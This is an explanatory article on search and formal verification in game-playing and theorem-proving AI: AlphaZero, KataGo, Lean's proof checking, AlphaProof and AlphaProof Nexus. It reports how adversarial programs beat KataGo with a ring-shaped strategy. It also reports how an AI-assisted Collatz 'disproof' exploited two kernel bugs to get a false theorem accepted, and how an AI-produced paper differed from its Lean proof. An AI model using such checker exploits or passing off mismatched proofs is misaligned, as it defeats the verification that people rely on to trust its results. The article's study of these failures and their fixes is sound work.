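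In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made a more direct measurement by comparing the full AlphaGo Zero program with its bare network, which played the move it gave the highest probability. The bare network reached an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

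The network learned its moves from earlier searches, and without a good network the search would spread its simulations over far too many bad moves. The program's strength therefore can't be divided into 2,130 points from the search and the rest from the network. More training can also shift the balance between the two. KataGo, an open-source Go program built on the same method, plays without search about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players.

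Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger. This is better evidence than a match against a handmade program for the claim that a predictor in a loop can outdo its own unaided ability, because the two networks had the same design, but one learned from search and exact results and the other from people.

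### What the rules determine

The rules determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move, when the game ends and what the result is. AlphaZero's verifier applies these rules exactly, apart from a few simplifications. In training, for example, a chess game that exceeds a maximum length counts as a draw, although chess has no such rule.

It is much harder to check whether a legal move is good. A winning move has to win against every possible defence, so a proof must contain an answer to each reply, to each reply after that, and so on. If the opponent has 30 replies at each turn, ten turns produce about 590 trillion lines of play. Unlike a completed sudoku, which can be checked without further proof, a winning move has no known short proof in general.

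In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, the time needed to determine the winner under best play grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the Japanese rule on repeated positions. Both results hold whether or not P equals NP. As with sudoku, they apply only to the generalised game, and the chess proof also omits the rule that 50 moves without progress make a draw. On a board of fixed size, a table of every position would in principle give the best move.

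Programmers have computed such tables for chess endings with six pieces or fewer, and for some with seven, by working backwards from finished games. These tables can verify single moves exactly and with little compute, although AlphaZero did not use them. Such a table is infeasible for whole games, since Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions.

In all other positions AlphaZero depends on its value estimate, which is learned from the exact results of games. These results are an imperfect guide to the quality of individual moves, because both players are fallible and a bad move that the opponent failed to punish still counts as part of a win. Such errors tend to shrink over millions of games, because an improving opponent punishes more of them. But this corrects the estimate only for the kinds of position that come up in self-play.

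### Learning the rules as well

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero that Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, shows how much of the rules a program can learn for itself. AlphaZero's search uses the rules in three ways: to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves at each point in the tree, and to recognise finished games. MuZero replaces all three with a neural network. The network turns the board into a list of numbers and predicts how these numbers change with each move, along with a policy and a value. The numbers don't have to represent the pieces on the board, as long as the predictions are good. The search can even continue past checkmate, because the network is trained to keep predicting the same result after the game ends.

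MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its learned model also remained effective in Go searches about 100 times as long as those it had trained on. In 57 Atari video games, however, searching beyond about 100 simulations did not help further, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model.

Their experiments also give some evidence that search helps during training. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced the search-based training with a standard method that uses no search. The program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

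MuZero still needs the real game to supply the legal moves in the current position, though not in imagined ones, and the final result that its value estimate is trained to predict. So a program can learn to simulate the game, but with this method it still needs an outside source to determine who won.

### Is it superhuman?

AlphaZero's reported matches were all against other programs, so the evidence that it surpasses people is indirect. In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo 100 to 0, and AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero. In chess, programs had been ahead of people since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Inferring that AlphaZero would beat people assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one.

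Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that the assumption can fail. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It used the same kind of search as KataGo, except that it predicted KataGo's moves with KataGo's own network. Training it took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won 97 percent of its games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs.

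In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

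An earlier attacker from the same project exploited a gap between the formal scoring rules and the way people usually score a game. The formal rules count stones that human players would normally agree to remove as dead. The attacker tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, when the attacker was ahead under those rules. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack completely. The ring attack wins under any scoring rules and has been much harder to stop.

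KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the later versions and two defences of their own. In one defence, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

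| Defending program | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
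| Nine rounds of defence, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on. New attacks also took more computing, and the new attacker that beat the nine-round defender at 512 simulations nearly always lost at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues could still train an attacker against every defended program, often with a small fraction of the computing that the defence had used. They also found an attack that didn't use a ring, which won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move.

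More search helps surprisingly little. With 10 million simulations, each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, and the undefended program still lost 72 percent of a 50-game sample. This is probably because nearly all those simulations end in the same mistaken value estimate. Applying the rules would correct that estimate only if the search reached the capture and its consequences.

The failure with the vision transformer makes it unlikely that the type of network is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself gains little from building or attacking such rings. If they are right, the exact verifier did not catch the error because the generator hardly ever produced games that would have exposed it. AlphaZero is not public, but another group attacked a DeepMind replica of it and won 65 percent of games when the replica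 ran 800 simulations per move. "Superhuman" therefore fairly describes how these programs do against ordinary opponents, including the best people, but they still play some positions badly and make some mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

### What people have learned from AlphaZero

Through self-play, the programs learned much that people already knew. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional Go and later preferred previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training. For chess, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that researchers could detect many human concepts in the trained network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game.

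*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap (2023)* describes a search for concepts that people do not have yet. The researchers looked in AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns linked to its choices in complex positions. They then showed four of the world's top grandmasters example positions for each pattern, together with part of AlphaZero's search. All four did better afterwards. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the study had only four players and compared them with their own earlier results. Still, it suggests that people can learn and use some of what the network learned, which wins against other programs could not have shown.

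## How does Lean check a proof too long for anyone to read?

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, whereas the rules of chess determine who won a game but give no quick way to judge a single move. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of the proof assistant Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, and mathematicians later adopted it for theorems.

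On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture states that all zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood set. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version written for people. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than people had ever written. A day after the release, the communities behind Lean and its main library announced that the proof was correct, although nobody had read it.

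### Statements as types

In programming, a type describes what kind of thing an expression is. The expression 2 + 3 has the type "whole number", so a compiler can reject a program that divides it by a word before the program runs. Lean treats statements as types too. A proof of a statement is an expression, called a *term*, that has the statement as its type. In an example from *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a real number $\rho$ has the type $\mathbb{R}$, and a proof that $\rho$ is less than 1 has the type $\rho<1$. Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has the claimed type.

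LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* translates logic into programming in this way. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one writes a function that takes a pair and swaps its halves:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
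  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement, where P and Q can be any statements, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The second line is the proof. It takes a pair `h` and uses `And.intro` to build a new pair from the right half of `h` followed by the left half. Lean's kernel works out the type of each piece of the proof from the types of the smaller pieces inside it. It takes these steps, leaving out the ones that introduce P and Q:

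| Piece of the term | Rule | Resulting type |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | the function's input | P ∧ Q |
| `h.right` | the right half of a proof of "A and B" proves B | Q |
| `h.left` | the left half proves A | P |
| `And.intro h.right h.left` | a proof of A and a proof of B together prove "A and B" | Q ∧ P |
| the whole function | a function from proofs of A to proofs of B proves "A implies B" | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |

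The kernel compares the last type with the statement in the first line and accepts the theorem because they match. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the fourth row would give P ∧ Q, and the kernel would reject the proof because that type doesn't match the statement.

### Tactics, axioms and Mathlib

People rarely write long terms by hand. They usually give Lean a series of commands called *tactics*, each of which changes the current *goal*, the statement that remains to be proved:

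```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The command `intro h` assumes P ∧ Q and leaves Q ∧ P as the goal. Then `constructor` splits this into two goals, Q and P, and each `exact` proves one of them. Lean reports that no goals remain. Working through goals this way is a little like a puzzle game, and de Moura quotes Kevin Buzzard calling Lean his favourite computer game.

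The tactics build a term like the one in the first version, and the kernel checks that term. A tactic can be thousands of lines long and full of mistakes, but if it builds a wrong term, the kernel should reject it. Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes *Lean* (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The kernel checks a term the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a tactic or a language model.

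A proof can also contain gaps. The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, so authors can draft a long proof out of order. Lean warns about it but still lets later theorems use the unproved one. Authors can also add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then use that axiom to prove it in one line. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The command also reveals any `sorry` in the theorem's proof or in the results it uses.

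Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes equivalent objects equal once one has grouped them into classes, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that is not empty, even if nobody knows how to construct one.

These axioms and the rest of Lean's logic could in principle contain a contradiction, which would make every statement provable. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro ruled this out in earlier work, assuming that standard set theory remains free of contradiction when one adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets. But a theory without contradictions can still prove false statements. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, therefore prove a stronger result. A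 statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, such as the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in that extended set theory. Anyone who trusts what the extended set theory proves about such statements can also trust what Lean's logic proves about them.

Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. When a proof uses a theorem from the library, the kernel looks up the theorem's statement instead of rechecking its proof, so each theorem needs checking only once, however many later proofs depend on it.

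### Why checking is easier than finding

Each row of the table above depended only on the types of the pieces it joined. The kernel can therefore check each step without analyzing the argument as a whole, and it checks a step in the middle of a 17-million-line proof the same way it checks a step in the swap.

Finding a proof takes trial and error that checking it does not. A mathematician who wants to prove R might look for an intermediate statement M, prove M, and then prove that M implies R. Any statement could be tried as M, and a bad choice may look promising for months. The finished proof term states M explicitly, so the kernel only has to check the proof of M and the proof that M implies R. A long proof involves many such choices, and the kernel doesn't have to repeat any of the failed attempts.

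The kernel is sometimes slow. To check whether two types are the same, it may have to unfold definitions and calculate, and even a short term can require a huge calculation. Authors can usually avoid this by spelling out more steps, which makes the proof longer but faster to check.

### The check of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge began serious work on the problem on 6 October 2026 and reached a proof on 16 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He suggested directions, and Claude contributed important ideas for combining existing methods. Mint (2026) quotes him admitting that he was publishing the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Normally the author's understanding, and then review by expert referees, guard against mistakes. Both were missing here, so confidence in the result depended almost entirely on the formal check.

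In a joint statement dated 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves this formal statement and not some other one, and that the proof is valid. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints the joint statement in full.

They stated the Riemann hypothesis using the definition already in Mathlib. It requires every complex number where the zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, except for the negative even numbers and the number 1. The exception for 1 is a technicality. The zeta function is undefined there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives it a value at 1.

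No program can confirm that this definition matches what mathematicians mean, but there is good evidence that it does. Experts in number theory and Lean had reviewed it before anyone had a proof to defend. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the definition. The project also used the same family of functions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, and badly wrong definitions would probably have made that proof fail.

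Dozens of people then compiled the code. Compiling runs the tactics and produces the terms, which Lean can write to an export file. Everyone got the same file. It contains only data, so any malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not interfere with the checks that followed.

The third step checked that the theorem in Alpöge's code states the Riemann hypothesis. In so much code, an author could redefine a symbol so that a line that looks like the hypothesis means something much easier to prove. The community therefore wrote a short new file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. A tool called comparator found that the statement in this trusted file matched the one in Alpöge's code. According to Lean's reference manual, comparator builds the untrusted proof in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where code should not be able to affect anything outside it. Outside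 the sandbox, comparator checks the exported proof with the kernel and compares the two statements. A second, independent tool also found the statements identical.

For the last step, the communities ran several kernels written by different programmers, some in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is sound.

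Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks, which HeadTopics and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) summarise.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | 175,187 modules (files), one by one | accepted all |
| lean4lean | the same modules | accepted all, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on calculation steps |
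| nanoda | the complete export | accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | the complete export | accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |

Sutherland also confirmed that the five main theorems, which include a generalisation of the hypothesis to the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions, depend only on the three standard axioms. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that his run of the official kernel on the complete export was still in progress on 22 November, so the time a check takes depends heavily on the program.

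The search for the proof lasted about six weeks, roughly 2,000 times as long as nanoda's check. That comparison excludes compile time, but it also excludes the computing Claude used, which was probably far more than one checker needs. Although Lean didn't supply the ideas, it allowed Alpöge to release an argument he did not fully understand and everyone else to believe the result within a day.

### Bugs in the kernel

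A proof assistant can accept a false theorem if its kernel has a bug. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`, even though it was wrong.

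skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes de Moura's account of what happened. When an author defines a new type in Lean, the definition can carry a parameter that none of its parts uses. In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped such parameters before checking them, so a meaningless expression could slip through. Kumar's proof used this to derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction one can prove anything. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short example and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

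The disproof had also passed nanoda, the main independent kernel, though only in a version a week out of date. Nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its code for these definitions is copied from that kernel. Kernels with a common origin therefore offer less protection than their number suggests. Still, defeating two separately written programs took two separate bugs, and updating either program would have stopped the proof.

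Another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, had come to light less than a week earlier, according to the Lean (2026) release notes. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not endanger people who used comparator. The Collatz bug did, according to the Lean (2026) notes on that bug's fix, which recommend that anyone checking possibly dishonest proofs also use an up-to-date nanoda.

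By the definition used so far, Lean's kernel was not exact in July 2026. Its logic was sound, but the program did not implement it correctly. This matters much less for honest mistakes than for deliberate cheating. Lean's ordinary interface catches the faulty expression in the Collatz case, so a mathematician will practically never trigger the bug by accident, and the false acceptance rate for honest errors was close to zero. But a prover who knew the trick could bypass the interface, send the definition straight to the kernel, and get any false statement accepted.

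Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean puts too much into its kernel. A larger kernel has more places for bugs, though Paulson grants that Isabelle has had such bugs too. Another remedy is to prove the checker correct. Work on lean4lean began this for parts of the kernel, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the effort exposed a soundness bug. Con-leche and con-ron go further, because their proofs of correctness cover everything they accept. An invalid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass these two as well as the official kernel and the other independent ones, which is very unlikely, especially since the Collatz episode had put everyone on guard four months earlier.

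### When the paper and the formal proof differ

Checking a proof with several kernels can't prevent people from misunderstanding what the kernels checked. The formal statement may be faulty, as in Erdős problem 124, or a paper may present a different proof from the one Lean accepted.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. It consisted of a paper and a formal proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and published its findings on 6 October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the team showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the result is probably correct. OpenAI replied that its models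 may have produced two different proofs.

If OpenAI is right, Lean's guarantee covers only the formal proof and not the paper that mathematicians were reading, so the Lean check would not reveal a mistake in the paper. Mathematicians had spent a month trying to follow the paper, partly because the formal proof had convinced them it was worth the effort. At a meeting in London in late October, Buzzard complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

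In smaller projects, authors can compare the paper and the Lean code themselves. *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026) presents a result about programming languages with 3,600 lines of Lean, which Claude Fable 5 first translated from a draft. The researchers carefully compared the Lean definitions and theorem statements with those in their paper. They did not need to compare every proof step to know that their theorems hold, but this leaves open whether the proofs on paper are the same as the checked ones. Hansen's team raised the same question about OpenAI. It will also come up for the Riemann hypothesis once mathematicians write readable versions of that proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft that explains the proof's methods.

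### Proofs that nobody understands

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, interviewers had been asking mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted but nobody could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the answers. Jordan Ellenberg said he would not personally consider the hypothesis proved by a Lean proof he couldn't read. Alex Kontorovich said he does mathematics to understand, and that checking an argument is not the same as understanding it. Daniel Litt distinguished a badly explained proof from one too complex to read in a lifetime. He said the second kind would make mathematicians more confident of something most already believed, but would change their working lives little.

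A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Ken Ono pointed out that hundreds or even thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. If Lean checked a proof of it, their conclusions would no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. Similarly, Lean's kernel can use a theorem from Mathlib without rechecking its proof.

De Moura replied that people can take a checked proof apart and study it piece by piece. Something like this happened after the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own proofs, about which he had lingering doubts. Johan Commelin led a team that used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify it "without fully understanding the proof", according to a Lean (2026) presentation. But the team had the advantage of starting from a proof written by a person.

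Mathematicians can also shorten AI proofs a great deal. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Alpöge has said his Lean code contains a lot of obvious junk. In HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, the number theorist Abhishek Saha expects that mathematicians can reduce the proof to under 10,000 readable pages, and possibly under 1,000.

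Not every proof becomes clear with time, though. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to work through the many cases in a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map. Terence Tao notes that nobody has yet found a conceptually clear proof of this result.

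## How did AlphaProof learn to find formal proofs?

Lean can check proofs automatically, so a program can practise on millions of theorems without a person checking its work. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does this. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof combines a neural network with search and trains on its own results, but it tries to prove goals in Lean instead of playing against an opponent.

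### Proving as a game for one player

A position in this game is a *tactic state*, which lists the facts assumed or proved so far and the goals that remain. A move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a new state. An attempt ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

A problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, gives four numbers $a \ge b \ge c \ge d > 0$ that add up to 1. The task is to prove that

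$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1.$$

The starting state contains these assumptions and this goal. Hubert and colleagues print AlphaProof's full proof, which uses two tactics. The first applies an inequality about averages from Mathlib to show that $a^a b^b c^c d^d$ is at most $a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$. The second, `nlinarith`, closes the goal by finding a way to combine known inequalities.

Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so the *return*, the total reward from a state to the end of the proof, is −2 here. Shorter proofs therefore have higher returns.

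The network has 3 billion adjustable numbers. Like AlphaZero's, it outputs a policy and a value, but the value estimates the return, in effect how many tactics the proof still needs. Choosing a tactic is harder than choosing a chess move, because the rules of chess determine a list of legal moves, while a Lean tactic can be almost any piece of text. AlphaProof samples six tactics at each new state, discards those that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state. It samples more only at states that the search keeps revisiting. With the published settings, the second batch of six comes after about 2,150 visits.

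AlphaProof has no opponent, so it never has to commit to a move. It keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and can return to any earlier state.

### Goals that split

Some tactics split a goal into several, as `constructor` did in the proof that swapped P and Q. To prove a goal, the search needs only one tactic that works, but after a split it has to prove every part. Computer scientists call a tree with both kinds of branching an AND–OR tree.

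AlphaProof gives a split state the value of its hardest branch, the one with the longest proof. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics. The split state has a value of −7, and the original goal has a value of −8 because the split itself subtracts 1. Another tactic splits the same goal into parts that need 5 and 6, which gives the goal a value of −7. The search favors this second split, although it makes the whole proof one tactic longer, 12 instead of 11. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage splits into parts of similar difficulty.

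When the search splits a proof into parts, it concentrates on the part that looks hardest. This saves effort, because proving the easy parts is useless if the hard one can't be proved.

### Turning a million problems into 80 million

A prover needs a new statement for each exercise, and people have written relatively few in Lean. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because it can start every game from the same position and reach new positions through its own play.

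AlphaProof also began with far more human knowledge than AlphaZero. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, and then learned to imitate some 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. It began learning from its own proofs only after these two stages. To supply exercises for this last stage, a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them different translations of the same problem.

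Experts formalised about 2,500 problems by hand to train this translator. AlphaProof then helped improve it. The translator wrote new Lean statements for problems that experts had already formalised, and AlphaProof tried to prove each one equivalent to the expert's version. Translations it proved equivalent were added to the training examples, which grew from about 7,000 to about 70,000. The final translator got only 60 percent of 50 representative Olympiad problems right on the first try, and 33 percent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

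A wrong translation can still be a useful exercise. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that $n^2 > n$ for every whole number greater than 1, and the translator leaves out "greater than 1". The statement is now false, and the prover can disprove it with the counterexample $n = 1$. Lean checks disproofs as strictly as proofs, so the network still learns from valid reasoning. The specification gap does no harm here because training doesn't require an answer to the original problem. Whether each statement is true isn't known in advance, so the training program randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it, with equal probability.

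Many faulty statements are too easy to teach much, and others are too hard, so a scheduler selects which statements AlphaProof practises on. It drops a statement once AlphaProof has disproved it, and almost never returns to one that AlphaProof has proved 12 times in a row. It gives priority to new statements and those with mixed results because AlphaProof, like language models, learns most from problems it solves only some of the time. An attempt starts with 250 simulations, and each recent failure on that statement raises the number by 17 percent, up to 16,000.

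Only successful attempts go into the training data. Every tactic in a finished proof is a valid step, even if a shorter proof exists, whereas the won games AlphaZero learns from may contain bad moves.

Lean can check proofs with little compute, but producing the 80 million statements to prove took about 100,000 TPU days. That was more than the reinforcement learning, which took about 80,000 TPU days (4,000 TPUs for 20 days). On average, each statement took nearly two minutes of TPU time to produce and about a minute and a half to learn from.

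Training greatly improved the network's prior. The final version solved about 30 percent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, a level that earlier versions did not reach even with vastly more search.

### Training again for a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof goes through a second stage of training, called *test-time reinforcement learning*. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the primes. Gemini then uses promising variants as models for more, repeating this for up to 15 rounds until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof practises on the variants and the target until it proves the target. False variants are useful too, like the mistranslated statements above, because the copy can learn from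 disproving them.

Hubert and colleagues tested both ways of using more computation on 258 past non-geometry Olympiad problems and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Experts had formalised all the problems by hand.

| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
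| Test-time training | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

More than half of the Olympiad problems that AlphaProof eventually solved needed only the trained network and two minutes of search. Searching 360 times as long raised the share of problems solved by 10.5 percentage points, and test-time training raised it by another 14.6.

The last step also used 1,000 times as much computing as the 12-hour search, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from the training itself. If search had kept improving at the same rate with each doubling of the budget, it would have reached about 56 percent at 500 TPU days, close to the measured 58.3 percent. The advantage of test-time training is probably larger than this gap because search usually brings diminishing returns, but Hubert and colleagues did not run a search with that budget.

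The table does not isolate the verifier's contribution either, because Lean checked every proof in every row, and its verdicts had already influenced the training of the network that produced the first row's result.

The extra computing helped much more in some subjects than in others. At 500 TPU days, AlphaProof solved 73 percent of the algebra problems and 76 percent of the number theory problems, but only 20 percent of the combinatorics problems. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so poorer exercises may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested this.

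### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024 an earlier version of AlphaProof attempted the five non-geometry problems from that year's Olympiad. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, although they could not translate one of the combinatorics problems on the first day.

Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions that satisfy this equation". Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It refuted 99 percent of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98 percent of those to problem 2, but only 7 percent of those to problem 6, the hardest of the contest.

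AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time training for each. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Together the two programs scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. The human contestants had nine hours for all six problems, and only five of the 609 solved problem 6.

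No AI system had reached medal level before, but two years later the result was well behind the state of the art. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI, proved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad in Lean for about eight dollars each.

### AlphaProof Nexus

DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof Nexus, let a general language model use AlphaProof as a tool. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a Lean file with the theorem stated and `sorry` in place of the proof. The model edits the file, and Lean compiles it after every edit and returns any errors. The model can also write a proof outline with gaps and send the gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure for each. AlphaProof ran only its tree search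 here, without test-time training.

One of its targets was Erdős problem 125, open since 1996. The problem concerns two sets of whole numbers, those written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those written that way in base 4. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers. In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues show, Gemini predicted that they do not and outlined a proof. AlphaProof filled every gap except one, Gemini broke that one into smaller steps, and AlphaProof proved them all. This established that the share is zero, as measured by lower density.

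Lean only checks whether a proof is valid, so it cannot rank unfinished proofs. Nexus therefore uses a cheaper language model to compare proof outlines and gives them Elo ratings to decide which to develop further. Mistakes in these comparisons cannot cause an invalid proof to be accepted, because the finished proof still has to pass Lean.

Nexus proved 9 of 353 statements from Erdős's problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the failures. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts seven problems behind the nine statements, of which Nexus unambiguously resolved four. The others involved variants, separate parts of a problem or an unclear meaning of "density". Thomas Bloom runs the website that lists the problems.

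To test which parts of Nexus mattered, Tsoukalas and colleagues then removed AlphaProof and the ratings, leaving only Gemini and Lean in a loop. This basic version also proved all nine statements. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones, including problem 125, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models proved any of the nine.

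The verifier was equally strict in all these runs, so the difference came from the generator. The comparison somewhat favours Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a system built around it had already proved the nine statements. Still, this selection alone does not easily explain a result of nine against none.

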